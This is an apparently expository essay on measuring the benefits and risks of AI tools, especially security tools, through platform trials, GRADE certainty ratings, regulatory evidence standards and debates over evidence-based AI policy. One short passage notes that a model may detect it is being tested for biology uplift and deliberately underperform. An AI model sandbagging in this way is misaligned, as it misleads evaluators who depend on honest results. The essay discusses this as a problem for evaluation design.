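Medicine can test treatments that change quickly in a platform trial. Several treatments share one control group, and researchers can drop or add treatments without starting again. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments began in March 2020 with this design. By the end of June, researchers had dropped hydroxychloroquine, which didn't help, and found that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives.

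A platform trial of an AI security tool could randomly assign 60 SOCs to three groups of 20. The control group would work without the tool, the second would keep version 3.1 all year, and the third would get every update. The figures below are invented.

| Share of simulated attacks contained | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 60% | 50% |
| Version 3.1 all year | 75% | 55% |
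| Every update | 75% | 68% |

The benefit of version 3.1 shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5 as the simulated attacks use new methods, while the updated tool's benefit grows from 15 to 18. Separate trials of the two would have needed 80 teams. The control group has to keep running because attacks got harder during the year. Comparing the updated tool's last quarter with the control group's first would show a gain of 8 points instead of 18.

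METR proposes a trial of leading models about twice a year, to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. It also imagines a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but most of this was fixed, so letting participants use another model would add little to the total. The proposal depends on the developer being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after release if a trial reveals a danger. It doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back.

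Unlike a drug, an AI model may also detect that it is in a trial. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests this as a possible reason for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results, because a model that detects a trial of how much it helps with biology might deliberately do worse.

### What people who ran the trials reported

In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one randomized, with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the views are mostly those of outside researchers.

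One interviewee was preparing a cybersecurity trial with a model that could run code and install software tools. The model then began to refuse more requests, though its name stayed the same, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. The interviewee said that such a change during a three-month study means "comparing apples and oranges".

Paskov and colleagues distinguish an update to the AI that reaches everyone at once from one that reaches only some participants, which they consider a threat to the comparison itself. That seems too strong for a randomized trial, which would still give a fair estimate of the average effect of access to the AI. But the trial couldn't show how much each version contributed.

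Users change as well. The interviewee from an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another interviewee said that even if a study were repeated with the same people six months later, the results would be hard to compare with the original ones, because the participants would be more used to AI. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture to the AI, although doing so might have helped them work out why an experiment had failed.

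A trial can measure how much AI helps people today, but a developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much it will help people in two years. One interviewee complained that people often confuse these questions. Treating today's result as permanent could understate the danger in a trial about misuse, or the benefit in a trial about defenders.

The interviewees suggested measuring participants' skill beforehand, randomizing within skill levels, or training everyone first. Trained participants, however, may no longer resemble ordinary users. The interviewees also wanted AI companies to guarantee access to the same version of a system for the length of a study. One pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway, which researchers could use as a natural experiment.

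Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems and rated only one, the changing model, as having little or no precedent in other fields. Medical devices change too. Surgeons also get better with practice, so trials of new operations often require them to have done a minimum number first. The new difficulty with AI is that a company can change the model overnight without telling the researchers.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues, after trial runs with volunteers, that hypothesis testing "does not make sense" for such studies. It recommends that researchers instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. These descriptions can explain why a tool helps and catch problems that a single score would miss. But without a comparison, they can't show how much the tool helps, which a buyer or regulator usually needs to know.

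### Disasters too rare for a trial

If no disaster happens in n organization-years (one organization observed for one year), the yearly risk could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 organization-years without a disaster. Even then, they would not know whether an AI tool had reduced the risk.

Medicine can't rule out rare harms in advance either. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, passed its trials and went on sale in the United States in 1998. Doctors found that it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 infants, and the maker withdrew it the next year. Begoli and colleagues propose the same kind of monitoring and recall for AI security tools. But monitoring finds a harm only after it has happened, which is too late if a single case would be catastrophic.

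Near-misses happen more often than disasters, so researchers can count them. Suppose 50 intruders a year reach the computers that control power grids, but almost none causes a blackout. A tool that stops 40 of them doesn't reduce the risk of a blackout if the other ten are the only ones skilled enough to cause one. Near-misses are therefore a useful surrogate outcome only if the tool stops the dangerous intruders about as often as the rest.

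Researchers can also watch real attackers in a simulated network. Gardner and colleagues built decoys that imitate whole organizations, including their computers, services and traffic. This lets them change one defence at a time and see whether attackers still get in, without putting a real business at risk. But the decoys lose their value once attackers recognize them, and skilled attackers who avoid them will be missing from the data.

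Begoli and colleagues suggest comparing protected computers with undefended decoys, which they liken to a placebo group. This comparison would exaggerate a new tool's benefit because most buyers already have some protection. Researchers could instead build identical decoys with the buyer's usual software and add the AI tool to a random half.

Engineers can estimate the risk of an event that has never happened by combining the risks of its parts. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails in one attack out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one attack out of a million. But attackers look for weaknesses that safeguards share. If one stolen password can switch off all three, and attackers get that password in one attack out of 1,000, the risk is a thousand times higher.

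A mathematical proof has a similar limit. The computer scientists Herley and van Oorschot, quoted by Woods and Seymour, point out that a proof about a model of a system guarantees something about the real system only if the connection between the two is equally rigorous. Often it isn't, and an attacker can get in through something the model left out even if the proof is flawless.

### Parachutes

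Nobody needs a randomized trial to know that parachutes work. Smith and Pell made this point in a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (2003). They searched for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and invited the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine to take part in one.

The joke is right about parachutes, but people have used it to defend much weaker treatments. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues, 2018) examined 822 articles that cited the joke and found 35 that compared a medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had started at least one trial for 22 of these practices. The trials showed a significant benefit for six practices, no such benefit for five and mixed results for another five. The remaining trials had stopped early or were still running.

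Even the six successful practices were not much like parachutes, which raise survival from almost 0% to almost 100%. For five of them, doctors had to treat between three and nine patients for one to benefit. The study shows that doctors' confidence is a poor guide to which treatments don't need a trial. It doesn't prove that every comparison to a parachute was wrong, because the practices most like parachutes may be among the 13 without a trial.

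A few security measures have effects so obvious that they don't need a trial. For example, a stolen password stops working once the firm cancels it. GRADE allows for such cases by giving more weight to very large effects. An AI tool that might prevent a quarter of breaches is not such a case, because ordinary differences between firms could easily produce a difference of that size.

*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018) reports a trial of parachutes against empty backpacks. The 23 people who agreed to take part jumped from parked planes or helicopters, from an average height of 0.6 meters, and nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury. The passengers who did not take part were flying at an average of 9,146 meters.

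Participants in the parachute trial were properly randomized, but the people who most needed parachutes had not joined. Programmers in METR's study likewise withheld the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. In a security trial, hospitals under heavy attack might refuse to join because they could be assigned to the control group, which would leave researchers with the hospitals that need the tool least.

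### Carrying a result to a new setting

In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Deaton and the philosopher of science Cartwright argue that people trust such trials too much. They accept that a trial needs few assumptions, which helps to persuade a distrustful audience. But they think relying on few assumptions is also a drawback, because science advances by building on what people already know.

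Randomization always leaves some chance differences between the groups. This is one objection to it, but a confidence interval already allows for these differences, and large trials make them small. Displacement is a more serious problem, because it changes what happens to the control group and does not shrink as the trial grows. A control group that secretly uses AI also damages the comparison.

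Most of the other objections concern how people use a result. When attackers adapt or a vendor updates its product, an old trial's result is still correct for the period and version tested. Likewise, the parachute trial's result was correct for jumps from parked aircraft. The mistake is to apply these results elsewhere without a reason to think they still hold.

Suppose an AI tool raises an alarm at night. It lowers a hospital's yearly risk of a breach by 5 percentage points if someone is on duty to respond, and does nothing otherwise. If 80% of the hospitals in a trial have night staff, the average effect is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. In a region where only 20% have them, it would be 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. Anyone who knows that the effect depends on night staff can make this correction, but they can't learn this from the trial's average alone.

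### Knowing how a protection works

Deaton and Cartwright therefore want researchers to discover "why things work" as well as what works. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, make a similar case for security. They answer critics who deny that security can be a science by arguing that other sciences manage without safe experiments, exact repetition or universal laws. Researchers can learn from carefully planned observation, check a finding under varied conditions, and explain events by mechanisms, meaning the parts of a system and how they interact.

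Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, find little agreement on what "scientific" means in security research, and complain that researchers ignore lessons that other sciences learned long ago. Spring and colleagues think security is already a science, and would rather ask why it produces unsatisfactory results.

Spring and colleagues also disagree with the view, found in *Towards a Science of Trust*, that tests can prove a system insecure but never secure. They object that this idea gives researchers little help in designing reliable observations. It doesn't help a buyer much either, because every product will fail against some attack and the buyer needs to know how often.

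Early rankings of medical evidence gave little weight to mechanisms, for good reason. The heart drugs in CAST had a convincing mechanism but killed people. Security engineers can rely on mechanisms more than those heart doctors could, because they study systems that people built. An engineer can check that a firewall blocks a certain kind of connection and be confident it will do the same at another company with the same settings.

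This confidence doesn't extend to most AI tools. Nobody can yet read a large AI model the way an engineer reads a firewall's rules, and a tool's benefit also depends on what analysts do with the model's advice. But a randomized trial can test part of the mechanism, as Microsoft's phishing trial did with its blind group. If most of the benefit came from the order of the emails, a buyer whose software already sorts them well could expect to gain little.

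## Grading the evidence and deciding how much is enough

The decision to buy a tool or change a rule depends on both the GRADE rating of certainty and the consequences of a mistake.

### Rating the claim that AI assistance reduces losses

Companies that sell AI assistants to security teams suggest that the assistants reduce losses from attacks. A testable version of this claim is that, among organizations with their own security operations center, giving analysts an AI assistant reduces yearly losses from attacks, compared with the same analysts using the same software without it.

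No trial has measured losses. The most relevant evidence comes from laboratory trials of Microsoft's Copilot and Dropzone's product, which measured speed and accuracy, and from IBM's comparison of breach costs. The table rates the trials and the comparison as evidence about losses. Its last column rates the trials as evidence for the narrower claim that AI assistants speed up simulated security tasks.

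| Criterion | Trials, as evidence on losses | IBM's comparison, as evidence on losses | Trials, as evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | Low, because firms chose whether to use AI | High |
| Risk of bias | No change, narrowly: Microsoft dropped some low scorers | Down one: no adjustment for staffing or country | No change, narrowly, for the same reason |
| Inconsistency | No change: overall results all favor AI | No change: similar gaps in 2025 and 2026 | No change: savings of 23% to 61% |
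| Indirectness | Down two: speed and accuracy stand in for losses | Down one: includes ordinary automation, and leaves out how many breaches happen | No change: the trials measured time on such tasks |
| Imprecision | Not rated: no estimate of losses | Not rated: no confidence interval | No change |
| Publication bias | Down one: small trials with seller involvement | No change: IBM publishes every year | Down one, for the same reason |
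| Certainty | **Very low** | **Very low** | **Moderate** |

In GRADE's wording, AI assistance for analysts probably speeds up simulated tasks, but it is uncertain whether it reduces losses from attacks. Nobody has done a study that could show such a reduction, so the assistants might still reduce losses a great deal despite the uncertain rating.

The largest downgrade is for indirectness, meaning a mismatch between the question and what the studies measured. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from kidney failure, which can weaken the bones. Early trials of new treatments measured calcium and phosphate in the body. As evidence about fractures, those measurements lose two levels, while bone density might lose only one because it predicts fractures better. Minutes per alert resembles the calcium measurement, while the share of simulated attacks that a team contains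 within an hour would be closer to bone density.

The downgrade for publication bias reflects the usual warning sign, a set of small, industry-funded studies. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of 11 industry-sponsored trials of a hemorrhoid treatment, with 40 to 234 participants each. The trials of AI assistants had 147 to 181 participants each, and the assistants' sellers ran or supported all of them.

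In IBM's data, the more a firm used AI, the less its breaches cost. That looks like a dose-response gradient, which could justify a higher rating, but firms that use more AI may simply have more skilled staff. The effect also doesn't count as large, since heavy users paid 0.66 times as much as non-users and the threshold is 0.5.

Other reviewers could reasonably differ from these ratings by one level. Someone who thought that faster analysts very likely prevent losses might take off only one level for indirectness, which would raise the trials to low certainty and change the wording to "may reduce". A stricter reviewer might drop the rating for speed to low because of the doubts about Microsoft's savings "at equal accuracy".

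The ratings will also go out of date. In 2020 and 2021, trials found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from Covid-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The omicron variant then changed the part of the virus that the drugs attach to. Nobody had run trials against omicron, but laboratory tests showed that the drugs were much weaker against it. The WHO panel judged the old trials to be very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. When attackers adopt a new method, a security team could likewise test its tool against that method in a laboratory before relying on last year's trial.

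### An effect large enough to matter

Reviewers also have to decide what they want to be certain of. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes certainty that a treatment has any effect from certainty that the effect is large enough to matter. The minimal important difference is the smallest effect that patients would consider important.

In one example, steroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. If the threshold for an effect that matters is 5 deaths prevented per 1,000, the whole interval is above it and the certainty rating stays high. If the threshold is 10, the interval includes effects that are too small to matter, and the rating drops a level.

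The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's study of Copilot in working SOCs, which estimated that incidents took 30% less time, with an interval from under 1% to 51%. A manager who would welcome any time saving has no reason to lower the rating for imprecision, but one who needs a saving of at least 10% to justify the price should lower it by one level.

### What the saving is worth to one firm

For a claim about breach costs, the price of the tool sets the threshold. Suppose AI causes all of IBM's USD 1.9 million gap in cost per breach. A firm with a 2% yearly risk of a breach would save 0.02 × 1.9 million = USD 38,000 a year on average, while a firm with a 10% risk would save USD 190,000. The table also covers two less favorable assumptions.

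| Average saving per year | 2% yearly risk | 10% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the whole gap | USD 38,000 | USD 190,000 |
| AI causes a third of the gap | USD 12,700 | USD 63,300 |
| AI causes the whole gap, but also raises the yearly risk by one percentage point | USD 1,800 | USD 153,800 |

If the tool costs USD 60,000 a year, the low-risk firm loses money in every row. The high-risk firm does well in two rows and roughly breaks even in the third. These figures leave out savings in staff time, and they apply only to breaches as large as those in IBM's report. A small firm's breach might cost far less.

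The last row assumes that the tool sometimes closes a real attack as a false alarm. For the low-risk firm, one extra breach per hundred years removes nearly all of the benefit. At IBM's average breach costs for non-users and heavy users, the firm's expected annual loss is USD 110,400 without the tool (2% of USD 5.52 million) and USD 108,600 with it (3% of USD 3.62 million). A buyer should therefore find out what the tool misses before debating its savings.

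Doctors make similar calculations. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) discusses how long people should take blood thinners after a clot in a leg vein. Someone whose clot followed an operation is unlikely to have another, so taking the drug indefinitely would bring little benefit and still risk serious bleeding. But a patient at high risk of another clot may need it for life.

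The claim that the assistant saves time is better supported than the claim that it reduces losses, and may be enough to justify a purchase. Suppose ten analysts cost a firm USD 1.2 million a year and spend half their time on work the assistant can help with. If it saves 10% of that time, it frees up USD 60,000 worth of work and pays for itself even if it prevents no breaches. However, savings in real work may be smaller than in a laboratory, and the firm gains only if analysts do something useful with the time.

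### When weak evidence is enough

GRADE separates the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* says that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. When certainty is lower, recommendations are usually conditional, so decisions depend more on individual circumstances and preferences.

In the 1990s, panels gave advice on hormone therapy that doctors understood as a strong recommendation, even though the evidence that it benefited the heart came from observational studies. Andrews and colleagues think the panels should have made a weak recommendation, either for or against. Women comfortable with the risk might still have chosen the therapy, while more cautious women would have declined it.

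They list five situations in which strong advice can be right despite weak evidence. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if it turned out to be wrong. In one, a patient's life is in danger and a treatment might help. The equivalent in security is ransomware spreading through a hospital. The security team may reasonably try an unproven AI tool that suggests which machines to disconnect.

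A cheap trial also carries little risk. At USD 60,000 a year, a three-month license costs USD 15,000. If the firm gives the assistant to a random half of its analysts, lets them overrule it and keeps its old software, the worst likely result is some wasted money and a few mistakes. The firm also learns something about how the tool works on its own alerts. A firm can reasonably buy such a trial even if the evidence about losses has very low certainty, but that evidence is too weak to justify dismissing half the analysts.

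A mandate needs much better evidence. Requiring 5,000 hospitals to buy the tool would cost USD 300 million a year. If AI caused the whole gap, the figures above imply annual savings of USD 190 million if each hospital had a 2% risk, or USD 950 million if the risk were 10%. So nobody knows whether the rule would lose more than USD 100 million a year or gain USD 650 million.

Another of the five situations is relevant here. Scanning healthy people from head to toe for cancer has an uncertain benefit but is certain to produce false alarms and use up scarce resources, so Andrews and colleagues think a strong recommendation against it can be justified. A government that still wanted to mandate the tool could phase it in at random, to keep a comparison group for as long as possible, and set a date for deciding whether to continue.

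Relaxing a safety rule is even riskier, because the possible harm may be much larger than the benefit. In medicine, for example, testosterone reliably strengthens bones and muscles in men who lack it, but weak evidence links it to prostate cancer. A panel of hormone specialists strongly recommended against giving it to men who have that cancer.

Suppose a power company must have an analyst check every alert before closing it, and asks to let an AI tool close minor ones without that check. An audit of 300 alerts that the tool would have closed finds no real attacks. By the rule of three used earlier for rare disasters, up to 1% of such alerts could be real attacks. If the tool closes 100,000 alerts a year, it could miss up to 1,000 attacks. The company should have to show that the tool misses no more attacks than its analysts do, within a margin that the regulator set beforehand.

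### Standards that tie evidence to stakes

Some institutions already require more evidence when more is at stake. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to use, first published its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* in 2019. The framework applies to products such as apps and diagnostic software, and has covered AI since 2022.

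NICE's framework sorts products into three tiers. Tier A covers products such as scheduling software, tier B covers those that give people health information, and tier C covers those that diagnose, treat or guide care. *Section C* lists 21 standards, most of which apply to every tier, but only tier C products must provide evidence that they are effective. For software that treats a condition, NICE says in *How to meet the standards* that it prefers randomized trials that compare the software with the care patients now receive. NICE also accepts less uncertainty when a mistake could kill or disable someone.

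Products in every tier need evidence from a pilot in the British health system. For AI, this may include running the product in "silent mode", in which it processes a hospital's own data but nobody acts on the output. A SOC could easily copy this by having a triage tool label alerts for a month and then comparing the labels with the analysts' findings. NICE warns that an accurate diagnostic test isn't necessarily useful, and the same is true of an accurate detector.

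A statement from the pilot site may count as evidence that the product worked, although it is not much better than a customer testimonial. Meeting the standards doesn't mean that NICE has assessed or endorsed a product.

NICE can also recommend a product for use while its maker collects more evidence. *Learning While Using* (2026), a conference paper about this route, says NICE considers whether the health service can safely contain the remaining uncertainty, as well as whether the product is promising. The same approach would suit AI security tools well. A hospital group could buy a tool for a year on condition that the seller pays for an independent evaluation, and cancel if the results are poor.

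American advertising law applies even to products that no public body assesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the benefit if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, and the cost of finding out, among other things. An advertiser that says tests prove something must have those tests.

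In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sold AI scanners to schools. Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the FTC, they missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. After the school raised the scanners' sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. In a settlement, Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

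A week later the FTC announced a similar case against IntelliVision, whose facial recognition software is used in home security systems. The FTC said the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that the software was free of racial and gender bias. Such cases can deter other sellers, but they come late, and schools had already relied on Evolv's scanners. The rule also doesn't cover a minister who praises AI in a speech.

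Begoli and colleagues propose testing AI defenses before wide use, in four phases modeled on vaccine trials. Experts first examine the design, and then testers try the tool on harmless and malicious software in a controlled setting. The third phase is a large test under realistic conditions, and the fourth is a monitored release in which the tool can be recalled. Each phase exposes more people to a possible failure, so a tool must pass each one before moving to the next.

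The researchers had already run tests like the early phases for the US Navy. In one, they gave malware detectors 100,000 files, and in another they launched hundreds of simulated attacks on a network with imitation users. As of 2021, they had not completed a pilot in real conditions. They also expect recalls to be difficult, since customers may be under contract or reluctant to give up something they have paid for. A more basic limitation is that the early phases measure detection, so a tool could pass them without reducing anyone's losses.

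In 2026, Mukundan and colleagues proposed the "validity case", a written argument that the evidence supports a particular use of an AI system. The institution using the system has to state what it claims, what could undermine the claim, why the evidence applies in its setting, and who can suspend the system if something changes. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold. An assessor should ask for more evidence when errors would be severe or hard to reverse, and shouldn't average the evidence across points, because strong evidence on one could hide a serious weakness on another.

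The proposal is about systems used to judge people, such as job applicants, but its four possible findings would also apply to a security tool. The examples in the table are invented.

| Assessor's finding | What should follow | Example for an AI triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no clear meaning | Reword or withdraw it | The seller says the tool makes a network "resilient" |
| The claim is clear but the evidence is insufficient | Get better evidence, narrow the use or wait | Nobody has checked the alerts that the tool closes |
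| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | The tool ranks alerts, but analysts close them |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and review past decisions | The tool misses a new kind of malware, so the team rechecks old alerts |

Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether validity cases lead to better decisions, and warn that a completed template guarantees nothing.

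### Should regulators wait for proof?

Governments have to decide whether to regulate AI while the evidence is still poor. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma" in its first edition in January 2025. Measures adopted early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for strong evidence of a danger may be unprepared for it, especially if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

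In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also from 2025, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against demanding a high standard of proof before regulating. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to delay regulation for years. In their view, a high standard also makes governments neglect risks that are hard to study. They want the first rules to produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

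Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors put more emphasis on evidence in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* that year. They want policy to follow scientific understanding, not hype, but also to speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, monitoring harms after release, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

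Both groups would make companies reveal more now, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Requiring disclosure now seems right, because a reporting rule is much less burdensome than a ban and easier to repeal, so it needs less evidence. The harder disagreement is over rules that restrict what companies may build or sell before anyone has observed serious harm. If the first clear evidence is a disaster, collecting more data may not settle that disagreement in time.

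Claims that AI prevents attacks and warnings of harm should have their certainty rated in the same way, even if we demand a trial for the claims and act on the warnings with much less evidence. People who warn of harm can have interests too, such as a rival product to sell or research to fund, and an alarming benchmark score is as much a surrogate as a reassuring one.

The certainty needed to act can depend on what the action costs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI tool will cause a disaster costing USD 100 million, for an expected loss of USD 5 million. It is worth spending USD 1 million on a human check that would prevent the disaster, but not giving up USD 20 million in benefits by banning the tool. Neither decision requires proof that the disaster will happen. Some losses, such as deaths, are hard to express in dollars, and people may reasonably pay extra to avoid irreversible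 losses.

This reasoning also applies to claims that AI is beneficial. If driverless cars prevent most serious crashes, people will be injured while regulators wait for more proof, and regulators should count those injuries too.

A safety rule is also an intervention, so claims about its benefits need evidence. The calculation above assumes that a human check would prevent the disaster. But in Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared. If a check fails that often, it prevents only 54% of the expected loss, or USD 2.7 million. The check is still worth USD 1 million, but a regulator who assumed it was foolproof might approve a tool that should not be connected to a power grid.
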